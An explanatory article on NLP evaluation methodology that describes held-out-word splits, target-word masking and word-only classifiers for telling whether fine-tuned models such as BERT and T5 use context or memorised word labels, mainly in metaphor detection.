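# Testing whether fine-tuned language models use context or memorised words: masking and word-only tests

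## The question and the three tests

Many natural language processing tasks require a model to label one word in a sentence, for example by deciding whether a verb is literal or metaphorical, which sense of *bank* the writer meant, or whether *Washington* names a person or a city. Researchers often build such a model by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled sentences for the task. The fine-tuned model often scores well on new sentences. It may do so by using the context around the word it has to label (the target word), or by relying on the label that word usually had in training, which is called lexical memorisation. Three tests help to distinguish the two: keeping chosen words out of fine-tuning, hiding the target word, and training a classifier on the target word alone.

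Verb metaphors are a convenient example. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026) uses the sentence "The committee absorbed the cost". A model receives the sentence with *absorbed* marked and must answer "metaphorical" or "literal". The right answer is "metaphorical", because the sentence describes a financial event in terms of a physical process. The study's labels come from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, a collection of English texts. Its annotators counted a verb as metaphorical when its meaning in context differed from a more basic or concrete one. They also counted conventional metaphors, such as *risen* in "Inflation has risen".

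A model can judge whether *absorb* is metaphorical from the verb's arguments, the words for who or what did the absorbing and what was absorbed. A sponge can literally absorb water, but a committee can't literally absorb a cost. A model can also ignore the arguments. If most training sentences with *absorb* were labelled "metaphorical", it can give that answer whenever the verb appears. This shortcut would often work in the corpus. In the training portion, 92% of the 25 instances of *break* and 77% of the 256 instances of *make* are metaphorical, against 8% of the 53 instances of *expect*. Remembering the usual label is no help only for a verb like *find*, which is metaphorical in 49% of its instances.

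### What an ordinary test score hides

Most words in an ordinary test set also appear in the training data, even though the sentences are new. In *Neural Metaphor Detection in Context*, Gao, Choi and colleagues (2018) measured how accurately words can be labelled from memory alone. They gave each word the label it had carried more often in training, or "literal" if it had not appeared there. This lookup was right for 76.4% of the corpus's verbs, compared with 81.4% for their best model, a neural network that read the whole sentence. The lookup must get one sentence wrong in pairs like the paper's example, where one sentence is about teachers saving a drowning student and the other is about drowning in student loan debt, because it gives "drowning" the same label in both.

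Accuracy flatters everything here, because about 70% of the test verbs are literal and a rule that always answers "literal" is right that often. Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines two other figures. Precision is the share of the model's "metaphorical" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly metaphorical words that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

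F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and lies closer to the lower of the two. The lookup had a precision of 0.679 and a recall of 0.407, which gives an F1 of 0.509; the best model had 0.697. (Many papers print these figures multiplied by 100.)

F1 can also be misleading. A rule that always answers "metaphorical" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of metaphorical words in the test set, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is 0.46 for these verbs and 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of both labels (our calculation). We call a score that a rule can reach without reading the input a floor. The lookup scores about six points above the floor in accuracy and five in F1. Memory therefore accounts for over half of the best model's lead over the floor in accuracy, and for much less of its lead in F1.

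Memorising words also helps more when the words recur often. TroFi, another metaphor dataset, has 3,737 sentences for only 50 verbs, and Gao and colleagues' lookup reached 71.4% accuracy on it, compared with 74.6% for their best model. MOH-X has 647 sentences for 214 verbs, about three each, and the lookup's accuracy fell to 43.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A model can do poorly on new words with little effect on its average score. Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020), in *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, sorted the words of a test set by how often each had occurred in training. Of the 50,175 test words, 4,847, or about a tenth, were forms that did not appear in the training data. A fine-tuned BERT, then a leading model, had an F1 of 0.775 over the whole set, 0.535 on the new forms and 0.860 on forms with more than 100 training occurrences.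 One cannot attribute all of this gap to memorisation, because new forms are rarer words and the most common forms include many prepositions, which are easy to label. A fair comparison needs words that the experimenter has deliberately removed from the training data.

### From token to label

The tests interfere with a model at particular points as it turns a sentence into a label. A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps most common English words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces called subwords. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of *lower*, which a tokeniser can build from *low* and *er* even if the word was not in its training data. So even when a verb is new in fine-tuning, the model's earlier training data usually contained it, or at least its pieces.

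The model then looks up each token's input embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so researchers also call it static, or layer-0. The model adds information about the token's position and passes the whole sequence to the encoder, a stack of layers (twelve in the original BERT). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides of it. The top layer outputs the contextual vectors. The token *bank* has one input embedding, but its contextual vector differs between a sentence about a river and one about investments.

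BERT learned to do this by filling gaps. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It then trains the model to recover the originals. Some of the selected tokens are left unmasked because the mask token never appears in ordinary use, and a model that made predictions only at masks would be poorly prepared for normal text. The tests can use the mask token to hide a word because it was part of the encoder's pretraining, although it does not appear in the new task's training data when a model is fine-tuned on normal sentences.

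Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer on top of the encoder. The model computes softmax(*hW*), where *h* is the target word's contextual vector, *W* is a table of weights, and softmax turns the scores into one probability per label. When the tokeniser splits the target word, such as *unraveled* into *unravel* and *ed*, Kurtyigit and colleagues first average the vectors of the pieces. Training adjusts *W* and often the encoder as well. Because *h* combines information about the word and its context, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the prediction depended on.

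### The three tests

The first test changes the training data. The experimenter chooses a set of held-out words, removes every example with one of them as the target from fine-tuning, and uses these words as targets only in testing. The comparison group consists of exposed words, which are targets in fine-tuning and appear again in the test in new sentences. The experimenter has to select words by lemma, the dictionary form that groups *go*, *goes* and *went*, because a model can carry over a label from one inflection to another. On forms missing from training, the BERT model of Neidlein and colleagues had an F1 of 0.638 if the training data contained another inflection of the same word, and 0.474 if the data contained no related form.

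In the context-only test, the model receives the sentence with the target word hidden, usually replaced with the mask token. In the word-only test, a simple classifier learns to predict the label from the target word's input embedding alone.

Together the tests give six scores, and the two explanations predict different patterns for them, as does a mixture of both.

| Score | Pure context use | Pure lexical memorisation | Mixture |
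|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, exposed words | high | high if most words lean to one label | high |
| Full model, held-out words | same as exposed | floor | below exposed, above floor |
| Context-only, exposed words | same as full model | floor | below full model, above floor |
| Context-only, held-out words | same as full model | floor | about the same as full model |
| Word-only, exposed words | depends on the data | about the same as full model | above floor, below full model |
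| Word-only, held-out words | floor | floor | floor |

Real results are rarely this clear. The word-only classifier is a separate model, so its score on exposed words reflects how skewed their labels are, whether or not the full model uses that skew. It can also score above the floor on held-out words, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a label learned for *attack* may carry over to *bash*.

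"Pure context use" is also an extreme case and hardly an ideal. "The committee discussed the cost" is literal and "The committee absorbed the cost" is metaphorical, but the two are identical once the verb is hidden. A model that does the task properly compares the verb with its arguments, so it should do worse when the verb is hidden, as much on held-out words as on exposed ones. A drop in the context-only test is therefore not by itself a sign of memorisation.

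### "Animal" as a typical category word

The worry is older than BERT, and it arose over pairs of words without a sentence around them. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that decide whether one word entails another, as *cat* entails *animal*. Each word was represented by a single fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in Wikipedia. Earlier work had reported good results from joining the two vectors end to end or subtracting one from the other. Levy and colleagues tried nine kinds of vector on five datasets, with two types of classifier.

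They first gave a classifier only the identity of *y*. The words were coded to have nothing in common with each other, so the classifier could only memorise them. On BLESS, the largest dataset, it scored an F1 of 0.960, and adding the word vectors left the score unchanged. The paper calls this effect lexical memorization. After enough positive examples with *animal* in second place, a classifier accepts anything paired with *animal*.

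To prevent this, they used a lexical split, which divides the vocabulary so that training and test pairs have no words in common. They had to discard about half of each dataset because the two words in those pairs fell on different sides of the split. They then compared the best classifier with one given only the vector of *y*. We calculated the last column below from the share of positive pairs in each full dataset; the shares in the split test sets may differ somewhat.

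| Dataset | Random split: identity of *y* only | Random split: word vectors added | Lexical split: best classifier | Lexical split: vector of *y* only | Floor: always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.46 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.17 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.67 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.70 |
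| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.14 |

In four of the five datasets, seeing *x* as well as *y* added less than five points to a classifier's score. This small difference means little on the Kotlerman and Turney data, where neither lexical-split classifier beats a rule that always answers "yes". The main evidence comes from BLESS and the Levy data, the two largest sets, where the classifiers clearly learned something and nearly all of what they learned concerned *y*.

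Levy and colleagues also tested directly whether classifiers had learned the relation. They recombined words from the true pairs in each test set into mismatches such as (*banana*, *animal*). A classifier that had learned the relation would accept the true pairs and reject the mismatches. Across all datasets and configurations, the classifiers accepted mismatches at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs. At that ratio, a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the mismatches.

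The cause is partly algebraic. A linear support vector machine, one of the classifiers they used, judges a new pair (*x*, *y*) by its similarity to training pairs (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ). With the vectors joined end to end, that similarity is

*x*·*x*ₛ + *y*·*y*ₛ.

Subtracting the vectors adds two more terms, −*x*·*y*ₛ and −*y*·*x*ₛ. Neither version contains *x*·*y*, so the classifier cannot check whether the two words of the new pair are related. Classifiers that included this term accepted a smaller share of mismatched pairs (0.618 times the share of true pairs they accepted), but a version built around it raised F1 on three of the five datasets and lowered it on the other two.

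The mismatches came from the lexical split, so the classifiers were not recalling labels for *animal*. They had learned a general property of category words, which tend to follow *other* or precede *such*, as in "animals such as cats". That property carries over to words absent from training. A classifier can therefore score well on held-out words without comparing words at all, so the held-out test needs to be paired with the word-only test.

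Levy and colleagues cite similar findings from 2014 by two other groups, and *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) and *Instantiation* (2018) each credit one of those groups alongside them. Lexical splits soon spread to related tasks. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) reports results on both random and lexical splits, although the lexical split reduced its 70,679 pairs to 28,295. It also makes the fair objection that how often a word serves as a category is real information, which a model may benefit from using. Similarly, knowing that *break* is usually metaphorical is a sensible starting point, but it does harm when the sentence indicates a literal use, and it doesn't help with a verb the model has no labels for.

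An encoder's layers let every word interact with every other, so it does not have the same algebraic flaw. Experiments are needed to show whether a fine-tuned model uses those interactions, and the question still applies to larger models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used descriptions that share most of their words but differ in an object, an attribute or a relation. Errors driven by the shared words stayed frequent even in the models' upper layers. They also remained after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. For metaphor, *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) found that the associations models such as GPT-4 and o3-mini attach to a metaphor often stay the same when the context changes. The paper notes that a word's usual associations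 and its context sometimes support the same reading, so a model that keeps to that reading may have used either.

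## Keeping words out of fine-tuning

Deleting a word's labelled examples before fine-tuning is easy, but choosing which words to hold out and finding out what the model already knows or can still learn about them is harder.

### Choosing and removing the words

The experimenter first decides what counts as one word. Holding out only the form *broke* would leave *breaks* in the training data, so the unit should be at least the lemma. Holding out a whole word family also removes derived words such as *breakage* and *unbreakable*, but this leaves less training data and requires some arbitrary decisions about which words belong to the family.

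Research on morphological inflection shows how much this choice can matter. In that task, a model receives a lemma and a description, such as *walk* and "past tense", and has to produce the matching form, *walked*. Researchers usually divided the data by form, so a model tested on *walked* might have trained on *walking*. Average accuracy was above 90%, which made the task look nearly solved. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2022) divided the data by lemma instead. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average for languages with plentiful data, and by up to 95 points for languages with little data. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) had already concluded that shared lemmas hid the difficulty of the task.

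The drop in accuracy from seen to unseen lemmas depends on how the experimenter splits the data. Payne and Kodner report in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That* that published estimates of the drop range from 0% to 30%. Their own splitting algorithm gave an average drop of 11%. They also found that the number of different lemmas in training affected accuracy on unseen lemmas much more than on seen ones. If the same holds for metaphor, a model should be more accurate on held-out verbs after training on the VU Amsterdam corpus, which has about two thousand verbs, than on TroFi, which has 50.

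A test item can also be only partly new. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) sorts items by whether the training data contained the lemma, the grammatical category, both (but never together) or neither. Similarly, in a labelling task, an experimenter could delete only the metaphorical examples of *break* from the training data. A model relying on memory would then mislabel every metaphorical test sentence containing the verb. Deleting all the examples of *break* is a milder test, because it leaves the model with no remembered label for the verb.

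The next choice is a minimum frequency, since each held-out word must supply enough test sentences. Kurtyigit and colleagues required at least 20 occurrences in the training data and drew 20 test sentences per verb. Drawing the same number for each verb also keeps the most common verbs from dominating the result. *Go* alone accounts for 660 of the 2,358 examples they removed, or 28% (our calculation). The drawback of a minimum frequency is that the results provide little evidence about rare verbs, for which a model most needs to generalise.

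The held-out words should also differ in their usual labels. If most were literal, a model that labelled every unfamiliar verb "literal" would look competent. Kurtyigit and colleagues ranked the verbs by their share of metaphorical uses and took ten from the top, ten near 50%, and ten mostly literal verbs whose shares mirrored those of the first ten. This made half the test sentences metaphorical, compared with 30% in the ordinary test set. The higher proportion raises the F1 floor, so scores on the two kinds of test set are not comparable.

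The exposed words need the same mixture. They must occur in both the training and the test data, which leaves fewer candidates, so Kurtyigit and colleagues had to lower the minimum to 10 occurrences and accept looser groups. Some of their "metaphorical" exposed verbs are metaphorical in only 62% of uses, while the minimum for the held-out ones is 77%. The two sets are still well matched in one important respect, because always choosing each verb's more common label in the test sentences would be right on 69% of the exposed sentences and 71% of the held-out ones (our calculation).

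Counting the targets after the deletion is a useful check on the filter. Kurtyigit and colleagues' training set shrank from 17,240 examples to 14,882, which matches the counts they give for the individual verbs. But the number of distinct target lemmas fell by only 27, from 2,190 to 2,163, although they held out 30 verbs. They do not explain the difference. It may reflect how they counted lemmas, but a mismatch like this could also mean that some examples escaped the filter.

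Finally, the experimenter checks that the smaller training set still produces a normal model. On the ordinary test set, F1 barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.706, but precision rose from 0.681 to 0.754 and recall fell from 0.755 to 0.663. The new model therefore predicted "metaphorical" about a fifth less often (our calculation). Some of this may be chance, since recall ranged from 0.667 to 0.763 across ten runs on the full data that differed only in random seed. But a model that predicts "metaphorical" less often will miss more metaphors among the held-out verbs for reasons unrelated to those verbs. The experimenter should therefore score exposed and held-out words with the same model, and fine-tune it more than once.

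### How held-out words leak back in

The procedure deletes labels, but the words themselves can stay in the training text. If *break* is held out and the training data include "She broke the silence and left the room", the experimenter removes the example that targets *broke* but keeps the one that targets *left*, which still contains *broke*. Fine-tuning can then change the input embedding of *broke* and how the encoder combines it with other words, even though the model never receives a label for it. Kurtyigit and colleagues removed only the examples that targeted a held-out verb, so their setup allows this. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) raises the same concern about classifiers trained on contextual vectors, since a training word's vector carries information about its supposedly unseen neighbours.

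A whole test sentence can get into the fine-tuning data in the same way. Kurtyigit and colleagues took their held-out test sentences from the training part of the corpus. That part has 12,122 sentences, by Neidlein and colleagues' count, and 17,240 verb targets, an average of at least 1.4 per sentence (our calculation). The model had therefore probably been fine-tuned on many of the held-out test sentences, with a different verb marked. It had not been fine-tuned on the exposed test sentences, which came from the official test set. This leak can only improve results on the held-out verbs, so it may make the gap between held-out and exposed verbs look smaller than it is.

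The strictest remedy is to remove every sentence that contains a held-out word in any role. For a verb as common as *go*, this would discard a lot of text, and the rest would no longer be typical English. A remedy that discards less text is to reserve the test sentences first and keep all their targets out of training. This stops sentences from recurring, but held-out words can still appear as neighbours in other sentences.

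Held-out words can also enter fine-tuning through related words. A program that assigns lemmas can mistake *found* in "They found a school" for a form of *find*. Even with perfect lemmas, removing *go* from the training data leaves *undergo* in it. Derived forms are a bigger problem in datasets that label nouns and adjectives as well as verbs, because *rich* and *richness* can then both be targets.

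Information about held-out words can also leak through the validation set. Researchers usually save several versions of a model during fine-tuning and keep the one that does best on this set. If it contains held-out words, their labels influence which version the researchers keep. Kurtyigit and colleagues avoided this by taking the validation set from the filtered training data.

### Why comparing different words is weak evidence

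Neidlein and colleagues took the words whose exact form was missing from training and grouped them by the closest related form that was present. Raw F1 scores fall steadily as the related form becomes more distant. But the groups also contain different proportions of metaphorical words, which makes it hard to measure how much a related form helps. This problem applies to hold-out experiments generally. We calculated the proportions below from the accuracy of a rule that always answers "literal". The F1 floor is the score for always answering "metaphorical".

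| Closest relative in training | Test words | Share metaphorical | BERT: F1 | F1 floor | BERT: accuracy | Accuracy of always "literal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another inflection | 879 | 24.0% | 0.638 | 0.39 | 81.9% | 76.0% |
| A derived form only | 290 | 19.3% | 0.549 | 0.32 | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| None | 3,678 | 10.7% | 0.474 | 0.19 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

BERT's lead over the floor in accuracy shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 and then disappears, as expected if related forms helped. Its lead in F1 is 0.25, 0.23 and 0.28, with no such decline. The results for synonyms are also hard to interpret. BERT had an F1 of 0.584 on new forms with a synonym in training and 0.442 on those without, but about 24% of the first group were metaphorical, compared with only 8% of the second. Holding out whole lemmas is still a sensible precaution, but these figures cannot show how much it helps.

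Exposed and held-out words may also differ in ways that remain after matching them on the share of metaphorical uses. One verb may have more senses than another, or tend to occur in sentences that make its meaning clearer. Such differences could produce a gap between the groups even if exposure had no effect, or hide a real effect.

A stronger design compares each word with itself. The experimenter divides the chosen words into groups A and B, sets aside test sentences for both, and fine-tunes two models. The first trains without A and the second without B. Both models then label the same test sentences. Suppose that a score is the sum of how easy the words are (*d*), how good the model is overall (*r*), and the benefit of exposure (*b*), if there was any:

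| | Model 1, trained without A | Model 2, trained without B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in A | *d*ᴀ + *r*₁ | *d*ᴀ + *r*₂ + *b* |
| Words in B | *d*ʙ + *r*₁ + *b* | *d*ʙ + *r*₂ |

The ordinary comparison uses only one column. For Model 1 it gives *b* + (*d*ʙ − *d*ᴀ), which mixes the effect of exposure with the difference in difficulty between the two sets of words. The crossed design subtracts along the rows, which cancels word difficulty. The words in A give *b* + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) and the words in B give *b* + (*r*₁ − *r*₂). Averaging the two cancels the difference in model quality and leaves *b*. If exposure helps some words more than others, the result is an average benefit.

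This arithmetic suits accuracy, which is an average over sentences. F1 is not such an average, so the experimenter should pool all the predictions made for words while they were held out, pool those made while the words were exposed, and compute one F1 for each pool. The experimenter should estimate uncertainty by resampling words rather than sentences, because twenty sentences with *break* share that word's peculiarities.

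The design requires more data per word because the test sentences have to stay out of both training sets, and the exposed model needs other examples of the word. *Share* occurs 21 times in the training data of Kurtyigit and colleagues, so setting aside 20 sentences for testing would leave one example. Fewer test sentences per verb or a higher minimum frequency would solve this. With more than two groups, each model loses less of its training data, but the experimenter has to fine-tune more models.

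Kurtyigit and colleagues used one fixed set of held-out verbs and one of exposed verbs because the corpus had few candidates. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* comes closer to a crossed design. It splits the training sentences at random, compares words found only in one half with words found only in the other, and repeats this ten times, so the same word can fall in different halves across repeats.

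### Words the model already knows

Crossing the groups does not affect pretraining, and the pretraining text usually included the held-out verbs. That text had no metaphor labels, but it contained examples of the subjects and objects each verb takes, and the model may use this information when it labels the verb.

Researchers who cannot inspect the pretraining text sometimes use word frequency as a substitute. Kurtyigit and colleagues took frequencies from wordfreq, a library that combines counts from several large corpora, and found almost no correlation with the model's scores on held-out verbs. The lack of correlation is weak evidence that pretraining did not matter. The counts come from other corpora and do not distinguish a verb's literal uses from its metaphorical ones. All the held-out verbs passed a minimum frequency, so even the rarest probably appeared very often in the pretraining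 text. Frequent verbs also tend to have more senses, which could make them harder to label and cancel any benefit of familiarity. The scores for single verbs are also noisy. For example, only two of the twenty sentences for *expect* are metaphorical.

Replacing the words is a more direct control. Researchers developed it with COGS, a benchmark Kim and Linzen (2020) built to test whether a model can use familiar words in new grammatical roles. The model translates an English sentence into a logical formula showing who did what to whom. For example, *hedgehog* appears once in training, as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and then as an object in the generalisation test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Models trained only on COGS got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but 16–35% of those in the generalisation set.

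Pretrained models did far better. T5, which reads a text and writes another, gets about 83% of the generalisation set right after fine-tuning. But its pretraining corpus, a large collection of web pages, almost certainly contains sentences with *hedgehog* as an object, so pretraining fills the gap that COGS leaves in the training data. Exposure to the test words cannot explain the whole benefit, however. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) reports that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on program code, also significantly improved results on COGS and a similar benchmark, although both benchmarks are in English.

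Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) replaced *hedgehog* and the other controlled words with strings of letters such as *bahufowu*. They searched T5's pretraining corpus to make sure the strings did not occur there. T5's accuracy on the generalisation set fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%, depending on the length and type of string. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

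One of their controls complicates this conclusion. They also tested the strings in the grammatical role each had in training, so T5 did not have to generalise to a new role. It got 97% of these sentences right with real words and 70–78% with strings. On new roles for single words, it got 96% right with real words and 74–80% with strings. The strings therefore lowered accuracy about as much in a familiar role as in a new one. Most of the loss seems to come from difficulty with the strings themselves, so it is weak evidence on whether T5 had relied on having read *hedgehog* as an object.

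In a second version, each controlled word became a new token with a new embedding, so T5 had learned nothing about it in pretraining. T5 then got 32% of the generalisation set right with the best starting values for the embeddings, and only 6% with two other ways of choosing them. This time the loss was mostly limited to new roles. With the best starting values, T5 was right on 79% of sentences that used the new tokens in a familiar role, but on 37% of those that used a single word in a new role. It could also produce the new tokens, which appeared in about 97% of its answers to the single-word tests.

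Even so, the low score may partly reflect how poorly a new embedding fits into a pretrained network. A smaller T5 got 28% right under these conditions, while a network of the same design without pretraining got 75%. A version pretrained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia reached 79%, so accuracy did not fall steadily with more pretraining. The sharp drop appeared only in the fully pretrained model, which was trained on a different corpus.

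Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with letter strings and extended it to two other benchmarks. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In GeoQuery, it turns questions about US geography into database queries. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with the original words, then with strings that alternate consonants and vowels, then with random letters. T5 and BART are pretrained, while the Transformer and the LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in order) learned only from the benchmark.

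| Test | T5 | BART | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation set | 82.9 → 50.0, 48.0 | 78.6 → 44.5, 33.5 | 56.1 → 57.6, 56.6 | 21.3 → 22.6, 22.3 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 70.3 → 20.0, 17.7 | 63.1 → 37.7, 23.9 | 64.8 → 60.4, 61.9 | 61.1 → 69.4, 59.0 |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 54.1 → 43.3, 43.1 | 48.2 → 40.8, 41.4 | 37.9 → 37.5, 37.6 | 35.8 → 35.9, 35.5 |
| GeoQuery, random split | 92.5 → 89.4, 88.8 | 89.2 → 84.2, 79.9 | 82.3 → 80.5, 82.7 | 74.0 → 76.7, 77.1 |

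The pretrained models lost accuracy on every test. The other two changed little except on SCAN, where accuracy shifted somewhat and results also varied widely between random seeds. On COGS, the Transformer without pretraining overtook T5 after the replacement. GeoQuery offers a rough check on whether the strings are simply hard to process. T5 lost about 11 points there on new combinations but only 3 or 4 on the random split, so this difficulty alone does not seem to explain the larger loss.

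The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sun and colleagues found a loss of 33 to 35 points for T5 on COGS, about twice what Kim, Linzen and Smolensky reported with the same two types of string. COGS averages also combine tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts contrast one task that models generally solve with another on which no model available at the time made any progress.

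Replacing words works less well for metaphor, because an invented verb has no basic meaning to compare with its meaning in context. A reader can't tell whether "The committee daxed the cost" is metaphorical without knowing what *dax* literally means.

### Teaching a model an invented word

Other experiments use invented words to control what a model can learn about them. Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020), in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, gave BERT a new token for each invented verb and trained only the weights added for it. They masked the other content words in the training sentences, so that BERT had to rely on word order, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. Its only information about a verb therefore came from one or two sentences and what it had already learned about English.

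One experiment tested pairs of constructions that accept the same verbs. English speakers who hear "I daxed the tennis racket to my friend" expect "I daxed my friend the tennis racket" to be possible too. The researchers trained BERT on one construction and checked whether it gave the verb a higher probability in the partner construction than in unrelated ones. Over 200 runs with different random seeds, it did so in 82% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. A separate classifier given only the new verb's embedding identified the right verb class 69% of the time.

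In its failures, BERT seems to have treated unfamiliar verbs as transitive by default. After one example of a verb without an object, it tended to predict that the verb could also take an object, but after one example with an object, it did not predict that the verb could occur without one. In some tests this default would look like successful generalisation, so an experiment with invented words needs cases in which the default gives the wrong answer.

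Another of their experiments more closely resembles how a metaphor model might judge a verb by its object. It gave BERT 12 sentences that paired six invented verbs with six invented nouns. The pairings formed two separate groups, and each verb appeared with only two of the three nouns in its group. BERT then assigned a verb a higher probability with the missing noun from its own group than with nouns from the other group. Neither pairing had appeared in the sentences, so BERT had inferred which objects suited a verb from indirect evidence.

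In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) examined what changes inside the model when it learns such a word. They built on a test that trains BERT on one sentence for each of two invented words, such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax". Training again changes only the embeddings of the new words. The test then checks whether BERT gives *wug* a higher probability than *dax* where a noun belongs, and the reverse where an adjective belongs, in sentences that share no vocabulary with the training examples. BERT generally performed above chance. During training, the embedding of *wug* moved towards those of known nouns, and that of *dax* towards those of known adjectives.

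The researchers then skipped the training and gave new tokens embeddings drawn from the regions where known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs lie. BERT had never seen these tokens in any sentence, yet it chose the right one 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair of categories, compared with 50% by chance. An embedding near those of known words was enough for BERT to treat a new token as belonging to the same category.

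A real held-out verb already has such a position, and removing its labelled examples does not change that position. A model that scores well on held-out verbs therefore can't be relying on remembered labels for those verbs, but it may still be applying a label it learned for a similar verb, such as using the label for *attack* on *bash*.

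## Hiding the target word

A model that has learned no label for *bash* can apply the one it learned for *attack*, but only if *bash* appears in the sentence. The context-only test prevents this by hiding the target word. The experimenter has to decide whether to hide the word in training as well as in testing and what to replace it with, and both choices change what the score means.

### Masking at test time or retraining

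In test-time masking, the experimenter fine-tunes a model on normal sentences and hides the target word only in the test sentences. Kurtyigit and colleagues did this by replacing each test verb with the mask token. In masked retraining, the experimenter also hides the target word in the training sentences and fine-tunes a new model on them.

In *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution*, Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2020) used masked retraining to detect metonymy, in which a name stands for something associated with it. In "Vancouver welcomes you", for example, "Vancouver" refers to the city's people. Most datasets for this task are small, which encourages models to memorise words, so the researchers replaced every target name with the same token, X. The larger of their two BERT models became more accurate on all six datasets, by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

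For one of those datasets, WiMCor, they used a lexical split. Ordinary BERT still reached 93.7%, and BERT with hidden names reached 95.5%. About 75% of the dataset's sentences are literal (our calculation), so both models did far better than they would have by always answering "literal". The context was enough for this task, and seeing the names made the model slightly worse. Verbs are a harder case because a metaphor depends partly on the verb itself, whereas a place name is little help in telling whether the writer means the place or its people.

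Test-time masking shows what the existing model can do without the target word, while masked retraining shows what a model of that kind could learn from the context. Running both narrows down the explanation for a model's score. Suppose that the word and the context each determine the label, and that a model has learned to use only the word. Its score would fall to the floor under test-time masking, but masked retraining would produce a perfect score because the new model can learn to use the context.

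| Test-time masking | Masked retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| above floor | above floor | The existing model can label from context alone. |
| near floor | above floor | The context is informative, but the existing model cannot use it alone or cannot handle the replacement token. |
| near floor | near floor | The context says little about the label, or there is too little training data to learn from it. |
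| above floor | near floor | The retraining probably failed. |

### What to put in the word's place

The usual replacement is the mask token, which is used in the encoder's pretraining. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared it with four alternatives: deleting tokens, setting their embeddings to zero, stopping other tokens from attending to them, and filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the model's predictions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two sentence-classification datasets and removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at test time. The mask token and blocked attention preserved the most accuracy. The better of these two beat the next method by up to 5.5 points, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token.

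Some of these methods fail when the model has to label a single word, because the classification layer uses the vector at the target word's position. Deleting the word removes that position, so the experimenter would have to get the label from a neighbouring word or from a vector for the whole sentence, and would then be testing a different model. Deletion also breaks the grammar, leaving "The committee the cost". Blocking attention to the target word stops the other tokens from using it, but each layer still passes the word's own vector to the next, so the classification layer would receive information about the word.

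An experimenter can also use a vocabulary token that never occurred in pretraining. Its embedding is untrained, so it is a poor choice for test-time masking. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky's results with T5 show how badly a new embedding can fit into a pretrained network. In masked retraining, however, the model sees the token in every example and can learn that it carries no information. Unlike the mask token, it also has no link to guessing missing words. An ordinary symbol such as X is a compromise, since its embedding is trained but reflects its other uses in the pretraining text.

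Researchers in relation extraction often replace a name with a type label such as "person". This keeps the sentence readable but gives the model some information about the hidden word. If most "person" targets have the same correct answer, a model can score above the floor without using the rest of the sentence. Substituting another real word keeps the input natural, but the new word brings its own associations. Li, Vasardani and colleagues tried this in training, making ten copies of each sentence with randomly chosen names. Accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others.

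The number of mask tokens can also reveal information about the hidden word. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing the influence of sensitive attributes on a language model's reasoning, replaces a phrase of *k* tokens with *k* masks. This keeps the rest of the text in the same positions as in the original, but it reveals how many tokens are hidden. For example, two masks in place of *unraveled* show that the verb is not one of the common words that the tokeniser keeps whole. That could help a model predict the label, because rare words may be metaphorical more or less often than common ones.

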